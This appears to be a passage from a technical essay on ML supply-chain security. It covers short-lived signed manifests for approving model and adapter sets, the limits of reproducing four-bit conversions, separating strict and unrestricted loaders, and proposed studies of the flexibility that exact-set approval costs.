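Outsiders would struggle to check such a record by repeating the conversion. Li, Wang and colleagues found that no two outputs they examined in NVFP4, a four-bit format, matched bit for bit. A record would need to specify the exact software and settings. Even the choice between ordinary rounding methods changed accuracy by about one percentage point on the task they measured. If users can't repeat the conversion, they have to trust the converter, and OWASP lists shared conversion services among the places where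 attackers can tamper with models.

Short-lived manifests make approval less of a commitment. A publisher could approve F3 for three days after a quick test, then renew the manifest if the full tests go well. It could also give a customer a week to try the old adapter on the new base. If the publisher withdraws R1, a loader that misses the notice can run it only until the current manifest expires. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that rejects expired manifests, though its manifests authorise a model's use of tools and don't describe releases. However, somebody has to keep renewing short-lived manifests. A hospital that is offline for longer than the manifest's lifetime can't keep using its system, so the lifetime should exceed any likely outage.

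A separate unrestricted mode accepts all 54 assemblies, and others, on machines that serve no customers and hold no sensitive data. Brandes argues for judging each artifact together with its use, so the same model may be acceptable in an experiment but not in production. vLLM's warning about adding adapters at runtime has a similar exception for isolated environments.

The danger is that the mode spreads to production. Red Hat reports that vLLM's runtime setting often ends up there because someone copied a configuration from a development machine, so a configuration file is a bad place for the switch. It is safer to build two loaders and give only the strict one the keys to customers' data. With remote attestation, the two loaders would also produce different measurements, so a customer could tell which one was running.

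### Measuring the lost flexibility

None of the work discussed here measures how much useful flexibility an exact-set check removes. Longpre and colleagues count downloads, but downloads don't show which components people ran together. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* records which models descend from which, but not how many an approval process would have delayed or blocked.

A study could use a service that lets customers choose their own adapters. Researchers would record every set of adapters that customers ran over three months, with its settings, and then work out which sets each of the designs above would have blocked. They would count a blocked set as a loss only if customers kept using it after a first try and it passed a safety test. The blocked sets that failed the test would show what the restriction prevented.

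Logs can't show which experiments people would never have begun under a stricter rule. To study this, a large company could randomly assign some teams to an exact-set loader and others to a loader with delegated signing, with the same testers available to both. It could then compare how long the two groups took to put a new adapter or urgent filter fix into use, how many ideas they abandoned while waiting, and how many untested sets reached customers.
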